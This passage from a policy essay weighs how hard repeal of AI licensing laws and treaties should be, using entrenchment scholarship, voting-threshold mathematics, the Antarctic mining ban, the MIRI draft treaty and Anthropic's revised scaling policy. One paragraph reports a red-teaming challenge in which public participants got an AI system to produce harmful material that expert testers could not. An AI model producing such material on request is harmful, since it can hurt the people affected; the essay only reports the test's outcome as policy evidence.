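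Posner and Vermeule also dispute the claim that tradition forbids entrenchment. Parliament entrenched the treaties of union with Scotland and Ireland, and they count these as successes because later Parliaments did not breach them until the nineteenth century. They add that it is odd to cite the habits of past legislatures as proof that past legislatures can't bind anyone.

In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), Rappaport and McGinnis defend the traditional rule against entrenching statutes. They argue that the framers took the rule from British and American practice, and that entrenching statutes would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes their example of a Senate rule against tax increases that would work just like a constitutional ban on them. Posner and Vermeule find support for entrenchment in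 Madison's letter to Jefferson, which mentions laws that a legislature can't revoke at will, while Rappaport and McGinnis cite other early comments by Madison against the practice.

Rappaport and McGinnis presume that entrenchment is desirable only when it is symmetric, meaning that a rule takes as many votes to pass as to repeal. The higher bar for passing should produce better rules, which compensates for the danger of locking them in. The majority of 55 would therefore need to win over 12 opponents before it could entrench the AI licence, probably by narrowing the law. Requiring symmetry deals well with Elster's case of a bare majority that expects to lose power. It helps voters in 2050 less, because they would still face a 67-vote barrier that other people chose.

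*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is also a reply to Posner and Vermeule, who had already listed Chemerinsky's earlier work on the filibuster among the scholarship that objects to entrenchment.

The filibuster is the main current example at the federal level, because the Senate's rules also make it hard to change the rule on ending debate. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) describes how a judge dismissed a lawsuit against both the filibuster and its entrenchment, finding nothing in the Constitution that expressly limits the Senate's power over when debate ends. But the Senate has since voted by simple majority to end the filibuster for nominations, so the rule wasn't secure even though the court had left it in place.

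### If every cause can claim an irreversible loss

An argument that authorises one majority to bind the next over AI might also authorise binding it on too many other issues. If all those limits were adopted, an election would change very little. Climate campaigners can point to long-lived greenhouse gases. Jefferson wanted a constitutional limit on public debt because later generations would have to pay it. Elster lists proposals to require balanced budgets and to make Norway save part of its oil income for pensions. Defence hawks could use Posner and Vermeule's protected military budget.

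The nineteenth-century jurist Thomas Cooley feared that legislatures would remove one subject after another from their successors' control. Posner and Vermeule reply that technology and politics keep producing new subjects. That is true, but new subjects would be little help to a majority elected to change policy on an old one.

The test drawn from Holmes separates some of these claims from the others.

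| Claimed loss | What later majorities could still do |
|---|---|
| Severe climate damage | Cut emissions and adapt, though they couldn't bring back the dead or extinct species |
| Heavy public debt | Raise taxes, renegotiate or default |
| Defeat by a rival power | Regain independence in some cases, or nothing if the conquest is permanent |
| Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic | Rebuild if enough people survive, or nothing if they don't |
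| AI catastrophe | Recover from a limited one, or nothing after extinction or permanent disempowerment |

An AI catastrophe differs clearly from public debt and from the climate damage in most forecasts, but not from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Anyone who accepts the argument for binding future majorities on AI should also accept it for those two dangers, where a rule would lower the risk.

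Passing this test is also not enough. Supporters would have to show that the loss could come before a later majority corrected its mistake, and that this majority would probably be misled or trapped rather than simply disagree. The claim that AI is special rests mainly on these two points. Neither is certain, and neither could be used to justify a safeguard against slow, visible harms.

Military rivalry is the most awkward case for supporters of an entrenched AI licence, because opponents can use the same reasoning against them. Opponents could argue that a dictatorship that builds the most powerful AI first may rule permanently, and that voters frightened by a minor accident will demand licences anyway. They might therefore try to entrench a constitutional clause that forbids any licence for AI models. Supporters can answer only with evidence that permanent loss is more likely to come from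 unlicensed AI than from a dictatorship building the most powerful AI first.

Opponents of regulation may not need an entrenchment clause, since practical entrenchment can protect an unregulated industry too. Levinson and Sachs consider practical entrenchment widespread, and ask when such obstacles to change become unhealthy for a democracy and how to distinguish them from ordinary politics. Few people answer consistently. Holmes observes that American liberals want firm limits on racist majorities but not on majorities that redistribute wealth, and finds conservatives no more consistent. Supporters of a 67-vote rule for repealing AI licences could test their own consistency by asking whether they would accept a 67-vote rule for introducing licences if their opponents had won first.

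### Who holds the ropes

Even if a majority had the right to bind its successors, it would still need a way to do so. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks what a political community could use to bind itself. He cites Thomas Hobbes's argument that a ruler who can repeal the laws can free himself whenever he likes, so someone bound only to himself isn't bound at all. Madison had the same worry about rights on paper. He predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending the right to challenge imprisonment in court.

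Anthropic provided an example in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

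On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks Anthropic had hoped for, and that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

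The Ulysses analogy fits Anthropic better than it could fit any legislature, because the company that wanted to be released from the commitment had made it itself. But unlike Ulysses, Anthropic had no crew to hold it to that commitment. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and the company could rewrite it without anyone else's permission. It kept other duties in the new version, including risk reports and outside review, and had issued three further revisions by the end of May.

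It is hard to say whether Anthropic did this out of temptation or better judgement. It had learned since 2023 that its competitors had not held to similar promises, and pausing alone may do little good. But a company that had simply given in to commercial pressure would offer the same explanation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from AI companies worthless. When Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence, they also cited similar promises by Meta and OpenAI, and claimed that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

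A law would remove part of the problem, because a company can't repeal a statute and a licence covering every domestic developer weakens the excuse that competitors are going ahead, at least until foreign ones catch up. But a legislature that wants to escape its own entrenched rule is in much the same position as Anthropic. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenching statutes. Levinson adds that even where judges do enforce a constitution, we still need to explain why people who control armies and budgets obey the judges.

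Madison proposed giving power to people whose own interests would lead them to defend the rule. Levinson thinks this can work, and that institutions for making decisions may last longer than rules that require a particular result. For AI, that would favour an independent licensing office with a stake in its own survival over a clause that merely forbids repeal.

Elster found almost nothing outside a society that could bind it, except international bodies with real powers, such as the International Monetary Fund. Even these bodies can only penalize a country for breaking its word, and the same is true of the nineteen other governments in the licence treaty.

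## How hard repeal should be

People who write a barrier to repeal into a constitution have to decide whether ending the AI licence should take 51 votes out of 100, or 67, or 90, or whether to forbid repeal altogether. Each increase would block some wrongful repeals, but also some justified ones.

### A test for the two errors

A barrier is worthwhile if

P(needed) × fall in wrongful repeals × loss from catastrophe > P(mistaken) × fall in justified repeals × loss from retention

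P(needed) is the chance that the country will still need the licence when a later majority wants to end it, and P(mistaken) is the chance that the licence will by then do more harm than good. The fall in wrongful repeals is how much the barrier lowers the chance that a later majority ends a licence the country needs. The fall in justified repeals is how much it lowers the chance that a later majority ends a licence the country would be better off without. The loss from catastrophe has to account for the chance that repeal leads to a catastrophe before anybody restores the licence, since most wrongful repeals might do no harm. The loss from retention depends on the kind of error lawmakers have entrenched, and ranges from delayed software to a blocked safety method.

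In the earlier example, the country has a 60 per cent chance of still needing the licence in ten years, and a later majority would repeal a needed licence 20 per cent of the time and an unneeded one 80 per cent. Suppose a two-thirds rule cuts these figures to 5 and 30 per cent. The rule then has a 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09, chance of preventing a wrongful repeal and a 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, chance of causing a wrongful retention. It is worthwhile if a wrongful repeal does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a wrongful retention. If wrongful retention would lead to 10 million deaths and extinction to eight billion, the rule is worthwhile when a wrongful repeal has more than about a 0.28 per cent chance of ending in extinction. If lawmakers were 95 per cent sure that the country would still need the licence, that threshold would fall to about 0.02 per cent.

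The fall in wrongful repeals is easy to overestimate. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018) describes how Congress in 2011 capped its own spending for ten years and backed the caps with automatic cuts. Later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. No supermajority rule protected them, so a constitutional barrier would presumably hold better. But if racing governments found ways round the two-thirds rule, it might cut wrongful repeals only from 20 to 18 per cent while still blocking most of the justified ones. A wrongful repeal would then have to be about 17 times as bad as a wrongful retention to justify the rule.

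The test also applies to each further increase in the threshold. If requiring 67 votes already stops nearly all wrongful repeals, requiring 75 mainly blocks justified ones, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

### From stakes to a number of votes

If 90 members out of 100 conclude that the licence is useless, they are more likely to be right than if 51 do. The size of the majority can therefore show whether repeal is safe enough, given the stakes.

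Suppose the members disagree only about a fact, whether the country still needs the licence. Each judges it correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. Before the vote, let

R = (P(needed) × loss from wrongful repeal) ÷ (P(mistaken) × loss from wrongful retention)

where the loss from wrongful repeal again includes the chance that it ends in catastrophe. If p is 0.6, a member votes for repeal 60 per cent of the time when the licence is useless and 40 per cent of the time when the country needs it. One vote for repeal therefore multiplies the odds that the licence is useless by 1.5, and one vote against cancels it. After a vote with a winning margin of m, the odds have risen by a factor of 1.5 multiplied by itself m times. Repeal is justified once that factor exceeds R. Taking natural logarithms gives the general rule:

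m × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) > ln R

Nitzan and Paroush derived this threshold in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984) as a special case of a broader result, in which better judges get heavier votes. Their *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) relates the best special majority to the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the body. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan later generalised several such results in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997).

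An R of one million is extreme but not absurd. Someone would reach exactly that figure by counting Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, giving a wrongful repeal a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in extinction, expecting wrongful retention to kill 10 million people, and thinking the licence equally likely to be needed or mistaken. The natural logarithm of R is then 13.8. With p at 0.6, each net vote contributes 0.405, so the margin has to exceed 34. That means 68 votes to 33 in a chamber of 101, where the margin is always odd if everyone votes, and 235 to 200 in a chamber of 435, the size of the US House of Representatives.

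If p is only 0.51, each net vote raises the odds by 4 per cent and the margin has to exceed 345. The larger chamber would need 391 votes, and even a unanimous vote in the smaller one wouldn't be enough.

| R | 101 members, p = 0.6 | 435 members, p = 0.6 | 101 members, p = 0.51 | 435 members, p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 (53%) | 221 (51%) | 80 (79%) | 247 (57%) |
| 1,000 | 60 (59%) | 227 (52%) | No vote is enough | 304 (70%) |
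| 1 million | 68 (67%) | 235 (54%) | No vote is enough | 391 (90%) |
| 1 billion | 77 (76%) | 244 (56%) | No vote is enough | No vote is enough |
| 1 trillion | 85 (84%) | 252 (58%) | No vote is enough | No vote is enough |

Huge stakes therefore don't necessarily require an unamendable rule. With p at 0.6, making the catastrophe a thousand times worse adds only eight or nine votes to the threshold, because each extra vote multiplies the odds. Members' competence matters far more: if p rose to 0.75 in the smaller chamber, 57 votes would be enough at an R of one million. A legislature that wants protection against bad repeals might therefore do better to hire good technical advisers than to raise the barrier.

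### Why two-thirds isn't a natural number

The same stakes require a 67 per cent majority in one chamber and 54 per cent in the other because the formula depends on the margin in votes, not the percentage. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2004) compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If the jurors are equally competent and independent, the second verdict is more likely to be right, because its margin is 14 votes and the first jury's is 12.

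A percentage threshold that suits a small body can work badly in a large one. List proves that if the required share is higher than each member's chance of being right, the chance that a justified change passes falls towards zero as the body grows. In the chamber of 435 with p at 0.6, a useless licence would attract about 261 votes for repeal, but a two-thirds rule requires 290, so fewer than 1 in 100 justified repeals would pass. A threshold of 235 would let through more than 99 in 100 and still make wrongful repeals almost impossible. No threshold achieves both in the chamber of 101. Its 68-vote rule lets through only about 8 per cent of justified repeals, because protecting against so large a loss with so few judgements requires a high threshold.

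Legislatures change size while their rules stay the same. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, notes that the German parliament had 402 members in 1949 and 672 in 1994. If every member voted, a two-thirds majority in 1949 meant 134 more votes for than against. The same margin in 1994 would have been a 60 per cent majority.

Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, reach a similar result from a different model, in which voters have conflicting interests and the rule has to balance a minority's power to block good changes against a majority's power to harm others. Assuming that the American amendment thresholds were right in 1789, they calculate that the equivalents for the larger bodies of 2008 would be 53 per cent of the House, 59 per cent of the Senate and 62 per cent of the states, instead of two-thirds, two-thirds and three-quarters. The model also gives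 some support to strong entrenchment. When the stakes are high enough, the best rule in the model is unanimity, because voters who could be ruined by a majority's decision want a veto over it.

### When votes count for less

The low thresholds for the larger chamber depend on its members judging independently, and real legislators mostly don't. Suppose 430 members with p at 0.6 belong to 43 groups of ten, and each group votes as one, so the chamber makes only 43 independent judgements. A margin of 35 then requires 39 groups against 4, which raises the threshold from 54 to 91 per cent. If there are only two parties and each votes as one, even a unanimous vote combines just two judgements and multiplies the odds by 2.25.

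Shared information weakens the evidence from a vote in the same way, even without party discipline. Suppose every member relies on one report from the testing office, and that when the country needs the licence, the report has a 1 per cent chance of misleading them all into voting for repeal. A unanimous vote for repeal can then multiply the odds that the licence is useless by at most 100, however many members vote, so if R is a million, no vote in any chamber is enough.

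Votes alone can't justify repeal here, but other evidence can, so this isn't an argument for forbidding it. If a separate research programme cut the odds that the country needed the licence by a factor of a thousand, R would fall from a million to a thousand, and 60 competent and independent members out of 101 would be enough to justify repeal. A threshold written into a constitution in 2026 can't adjust for such evidence, because it is based on the value of R in 2026.

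Nobody knows p for a question like this either. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson let observers learn about the jurors' competence from the vote itself, and find that the size of the jury then matters as well as the margin. In the chamber of 435, for example, members who were right 60 per cent of the time would normally split about 261 to 174. A split of 235 to 200 would be surprising whether or not the country needed the licence, and would suggest that the members were closer to guessing. If p were 0.54, a margin of 35 would raise the odds by a factor of about 270, far less than a million. This is a good reason to distrust the 54 per cent threshold.

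Predictable bias is the best argument for requiring a high percentage. Suppose racing and lobbying give each of 435 members a 70 per cent chance of voting for repeal if the licence is useless and a 55 per cent chance if the country needs it. A simple majority would then repeal a needed licence about 98 per cent of the time. With R at a million, the best threshold is 295 votes, or 68 per cent, which blocks almost all wrongful repeals and allows about 85 per cent of justified ones. List shows that the margin alone is not enough to judge a vote when members recognise one situation better than the other, and in this example a proportion close to two-thirds works very well.

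Bias against repeal reverses the result. If fear of another accident led members to vote for repeal only 45 per cent of the time when the licence was useless, and 30 per cent when the country needed it, the best threshold would be 184 votes, or 42 per cent. A minority vote should then be enough for repeal, even with R at a million. So the drafters have to predict correctly, decades in advance, which way later legislators will lean and roughly how far.

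Members may also already be taking the stakes into account when they vote. The formula assumes that they vote on whether the country needs the licence. If they instead refuse to vote for repeal until they are nearly certain that it doesn't, setting a high barrier counts the same danger twice.

A high barrier can change how people vote. When repeal needs 68 votes, a member's vote matters only if exactly 67 others vote for repeal, so a member with doubts may vote for it anyway, reasoning that so many colleagues can't be wrong. If many members think this way, 68 votes are weaker evidence that repeal is right than they seem. List mentions a model by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which jurors vote strategically and a unanimity rule makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely than several lower thresholds do.

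The model does not cover members who agree on the facts but value them differently. Two legislators might both put the added risk of extinction at 0.01 per cent but disagree about whether faster medical progress justifies that risk. Their disagreement is not an error that a larger majority could correct.

### Why an infinite loss makes the formula useless

If extinction is infinitely bad, as some people believe, then R is infinite and no number of votes can exceed it. Under the formula, a thousand excellent judges could not repeal the licence even if they agreed unanimously that it was useless, because they would still have some tiny chance of being wrong. By the same reasoning, nobody could repeal any rule that might conceivably prevent extinction.

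If wrongful retention could also lead to extinction, the infinite loss appears on both sides and R is undefined. If the loss is very large but finite, R approaches the ratio between the two chances of causing extinction, for the same reason that extra weight on worst cases had a limited effect in the earlier table. Suppose the licence is equally likely to be needed or mistaken, and the chance of extinction is 4 per cent after a wrongful repeal and 0.1 per cent after a wrongful retention. R then cannot exceed 40, however many future lives are counted. Even at R = 40, 56 votes would justify repeal in the chamber of 101 with p at 0.6.

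### Who gains a veto

A rule that requires 67 votes out of 100 gives a veto to any 34 members. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, note that such rules favour one option as the default, which wins even if few members vote for it. The licence could survive for decades without ever again winning a majority. Goodin and List accept that such a bias is sometimes right, as in criminal trials, where most people would rather acquit a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one. But they place the burden of justifying it on those who want it.

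Requiring 67 votes for either outcome would not remove the need for a default. Goodin and List show that no voting rule can treat both options alike, give minorities a veto and also avoid deadlock when one side has more votes. With 55 members on one side and 45 on the other, neither outcome would have enough support, and the default would be either to let companies release the next AI model without a licence or to ban its release. Goodin and List suggest an intermediate default for a mild medicine, in which shops may sell it without official approval until regulators are 90 per cent sure that it helps or harms. A similar default for AI might allow limited trials, but that would not help if a single release could be catastrophic.

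The 34 members could be the careful judges of AI risk the drafters had in mind, or they could represent districts where testing companies employ thousands of people, or take donations from a large developer that likes the licence because smaller rivals can't afford it. The barrier protects them equally in each case. In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg calls a supermajority threshold "a blunt instrument" for this reason and argues that minority vetoes often help the powerful. Senators used the filibuster against civil rights laws, for example. She concedes that the bias can be justified in a few settings, such as juries.

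Under the American amendment procedure, a very small minority can block a change. The Equal Rights Amendment of 1972, which would have guaranteed legal equality between the sexes, won 35 of the 38 states it needed. Schwartzberg counts seven missing votes across the senates of Nevada, North Carolina and Florida. Repealing an AI licence in the Constitution would normally require the same process. Any 13 states could stop it, and the 13 smallest together have less than 5 per cent of the population.

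Barriers to repeal can also hurt minorities that need the law to change. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority best because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. If a treatment for a rare disease is held up in the testing office, patients have to persuade 51 legislators under majority rule and 67 under the barrier. McGann's argument doesn't hold for extinction, because no victims would be left to overturn the outcome.

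### Barriers that work in one direction

Lawmakers could require 67 votes to weaken the licence and only 51 to strengthen it. Similarly, according to Goodin and List, nearly a third of American states require a majority of between three-fifths and three-quarters to raise taxes but normally only a simple majority to cut them.

The idea is appealing for AI because a simple majority could tighten the tests at once if they missed a new danger. A two-thirds rule for all amendments would prevent that. The two-error test supports the idea where making the tests too strict does little harm but making them too lax might allow a catastrophe.

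But the rule works like a ratchet. Suppose the tests take four months, and supporters and opponents of the licence take turns holding 55 seats. Each time the supporters win, they add two months by a simple majority, and the opponents can never remove them with 55 seats. After five such victories the tests last 14 months, even though there may never have been 67 members who wanted that. Opponents would have good reason to fight even a sensible increase, and so would cautious members who wanted to try a stricter test for two years before deciding whether to keep it.

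Lawmakers can limit this by protecting only what a large majority approved. Rappaport and McGinnis presume that a rule should take as many votes to repeal as to pass, and lawmakers could apply this to each part of the licence separately. If 67 members agreed to require four months of tests, it would take 67 to reduce the requirement below four months. If 55 members later added two more months, 51 could remove those two.

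Even this works only when people can rank the possible rules from weak to strong, as they can with months of testing. They can't rank a spending threshold against tests of each model, so somebody, probably a judge, would have to decide which barrier applied to the earlier switch from one to the other. Barriers also tend to discourage such switches. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) argues that when changing a law has a large fixed cost, such as retraining every tester, an outdated law needs a major change, but entrenchment encourages only minor ones. Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* adds that when voters' views keep shifting in the same direction, entrenchment eventually stops making a law more stable and only makes it less popular. If AI keeps changing what voters want from the licence, a high barrier could therefore leave them with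 a rule that is always out of date and no more stable than a statute.

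## Rules that bind but contain a way out

Lawmakers who fear that a safeguard will be repealed hastily can require more votes to repeal it. They can also decide in advance when it may end, what evidence is needed, and who will judge that evidence. A ban on mining in Antarctica already works this way.

### The Antarctic mining ban

In June 1988, the states that govern Antarctica adopted a convention that would have allowed some mining under environmental controls. Australia announced less than a year later that it wouldn't sign, and France soon joined it in proposing a ban. The states adopted the ban in October 1991 as part of the Madrid Protocol, which took effect on 14 January 1998, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

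The ban has no expiry date, although people often call it a fifty-year ban. Only the procedure for changing it will be different from 2048. Until then, every state with a vote on Antarctic affairs, known as a Consultative Party, has to agree to any change, as the official notes to the British *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013) confirm. From 2048, any of these states can demand a conference to review the Protocol.

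Article 25 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* lets the conference adopt a change by a majority of all parties, as long as three-quarters of the original Consultative Parties agree. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* counts 26 of these, so 20 would have to agree and any seven could block its adoption. All 26 would then have to ratify the change, along with three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, before it took effect, so a single original party could still stop it.

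But that state would be taking a risk, because if a change has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. The United States insisted on this exit during the negotiations. No party could leave this way before 2053, and seven of the original states could prevent it by refusing to adopt any change.

The Protocol also allows the ban to be lifted only if binding rules on mining are in force, including an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable. The states don't have to prove that mining is harmless. An AI law could copy this condition by letting a later majority end the licence only if it adopted another system for judging dangerous models. That would prevent a careless repeal like the revocation of Biden's order, but not a sham replacement, unless judges were willing to examine the new system.

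The precedent is weaker than it looks. Minerals left in the ground will still be there in 2053, but patients could die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped develop. The parties also keep reaffirming the mining ban, so it has never been tested against a majority that wanted to mine. If the 1988 convention had taken effect with the same protection against change, the states might not have been able to replace it with a ban three years later.

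### A ban until scientists and the public agree

A conditional ban on AI could end when the evidence supports lifting it, instead of on a set date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025).

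These conditions would make wrongful repeal less likely, because a legislative majority could not end the ban alone. But they could also keep the ban in place after it stopped being useful. Suppose that if superintelligence becomes safe to build within ten years, there is a 60 per cent chance that scientists will agree that it is safe and a 50 per cent chance that the public will support building it. If it remains unsafe, the chances are 5 and 30 per cent. If the two judgements are independent, requiring public support as well as scientific agreement lowers the chance of lifting the ban wrongly from 5 to 1.5 per cent, but also halves the chance of lifting it rightly, from 60 to 30 per cent. The public would probably follow the scientists to some extent, so requiring public support would change both figures less.

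The Statement doesn't name anyone to decide whether its conditions have been met. That is reasonable in a public appeal, but a law would have to specify which scientists count, how many must agree, and whether people who work for AI companies may take part. Public support is easier to measure. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll for the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that developers should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control. But a government that wanted to end the ban could time its own poll to get a favourable result.

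The scientific condition also covers more than whether a safe technical method exists. Scientists might agree that someone could build superintelligence safely but doubt that the companies racing to build it would make the effort.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full treaty text that sets limits on AI training runs according to the number of computing operations they use. Developers may train with up to 10^22 operations without permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a week. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and larger runs are illegal. Further training of models that existed before the agreement is capped at 10^23 operations.

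These limits can't stay fixed for long. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run of about 4 × 10^21 operations could produce what takes 10^24 today, and nobody would be monitoring it. The draft restricts research on better training methods partly to slow this decline.

A technical body would propose new limits. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. These two countries could also amend the agreement's main text without the other member countries' consent.

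A veto normally protects the existing rule, so China could stop the United States from raising a limit. But a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. A government that wanted weaker controls could therefore get them by vetoing every reduction.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives these decisions to a council of 15 countries. A majority could change the limits, and two-thirds could exempt particular activities. A single government could not block a correction, but a powerful country that lost a vote might be more tempted to leave.

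The November agreement has no end date. Its members would review it every three years, but its articles include no conditions for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, such as several years of success in AI safety research and a globally monitored development project, but the United States and China would still make the decision.

Leaving the agreement would be difficult. A country would have to cite extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests and give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. If the departing country then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use sanctions, or force as a last resort.

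All this makes it hard for one country to abandon the safeguard, but the two council members can still abandon it together. The exit terms also depend on enforcement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

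### Five years to write the exit conditions

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None lists conditions that would end the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses deal mostly with countries that want to leave before then.

For AI, such a condition could be a date or progress in safety research. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is better evidence, but governments may disagree about how much there has been.

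Finke recommends postponing the choice. Countries would limit the computing power used to train AI for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. The member countries would then have to agree to them. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

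This reduces the risk of committing everyone to a bad test written in 2026. But it lets one government end the safeguard by rejecting both the proposed conditions and the extension. The same refusal would keep the ban in force under the MIRI draft. Finke mentions a variation in which agreement among a chosen group of members would be enough. Members outside that group would lose their veto and might then leave.

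A country could also withdraw early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on the shortest time it has taken so far to build a large AI data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to respond before it was finished. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing the most advanced AI.

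When a treaty allows withdrawal because of extraordinary events, the withdrawing government first judges whether events qualify. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one in 2003 to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many countries reject that withdrawal as invalid, but their objections didn't bring North Korea back into the treaty.

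### Expiry dates, waiting periods and repeated votes

Ordinary laws can also expire. If the AI licence ended every five years unless 51 members renewed it, inertia couldn't keep a mistaken version in force, but it could end a needed one. To last thirty years, the licence would need five renewals. If each had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of all five passing would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

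Expiry also changes who benefits from obstruction. In the US Senate, 41 members could normally use the filibuster to block a bill repealing the licence, but if the licence were about to expire, 41 could block its renewal.

Arms treaties with fixed terms have been both made permanent and left to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members made it permanent. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The two countries extended it by five years shortly before it was due to end, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. Finke adds that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing for a rapid expansion, and that lobbyists can plan their efforts around a known date.

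A waiting period leaves the licence in force while legislators reconsider. Requiring a second vote after an election also lets voters intervene. Suppose a temporary panic gives a wrongful repeal a 30 per cent chance of passing each time, and the panic behind the first vote has faded by the second. Requiring two votes lowers the chance of repeal to 9 per cent. A justified repeal with a 90 per cent chance of passing each time would still have an 81 per cent chance of passing both votes.

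Requiring a second vote works much less well against a race, because the pressure may last. If repeal has an 80 per cent chance of passing the first vote and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of passing the second, the requirement lowers the overall chance of repeal only from 80 to 72 per cent.

Lawmakers can also set an expiry date for the supermajority requirement for repeal instead of for the licence. Repeal might take 67 votes for ten years and 51 afterwards. The licence would continue until lawmakers repealed it, so gridlock couldn't end it, and no minority could preserve it indefinitely. The drafters would still have to guess which ten years would be the most dangerous.

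### Triggers that change the rules automatically

A legislature can also agree on a response before anyone knows when it will be needed. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes laws with triggers, which take effect when a specified event happens, and sliding scales, which become stricter as models become more powerful. For example, a law could forbid companies to train models on research about people's psychological weaknesses once the models reach a certain test score.

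A trigger that tightens the rules without another vote reduces the danger that legislators will act too late. It doesn't protect against repeal, because legislators could change these laws at any time, which Skladany counts as an advantage. A later majority could remove a trigger the week before it took effect.

Whoever controls the measurement largely decides what happens. A company could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a rival might want regulators to use a test the company was sure to fail.

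Triggers that loosen rules are more dangerous. A law might raise the training limit after three years without a serious AI incident, but that record would show only that AI was safe under the old limit. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident on purpose.

Even a demanding safety test can miss weaknesses. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A law that loosened automatically after the first result would have loosened too early.

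It therefore seems safer to let triggers tighten a rule automatically but require a vote to loosen it. To avoid the ratchet described earlier, the stricter rule could lapse after six months unless the legislature confirmed it, much as the MIRI director's emergency changes do after thirty days.

### Protecting the tests but not the limits

A constitution could require an independent office to test the most powerful models and publish the results, but let 51 legislators decide which models count and what score they need. Like radical optionality, this approach emphasizes preserving a government's ability to learn and act.

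The Madrid Protocol similarly puts its mining ban in the main text and technical rules in annexes. A change to the annex on environmental assessment takes effect a year after the states adopt it at a meeting, unless a Consultative Party objects or asks for more time. Scher and colleagues also separate the purpose of their agreement from its technical limits, and use tests of new models to decide whether those limits need to change.

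This design makes it less likely that a country will be stuck with an outdated limit or lose the people who could show that it is outdated. But a majority could still set the pass mark so low that every model passes. It could also underfund the office unless the constitution guaranteed its budget, in which case judges would have to decide how much a proper test costs.

### If the safeguard blocks a safer method

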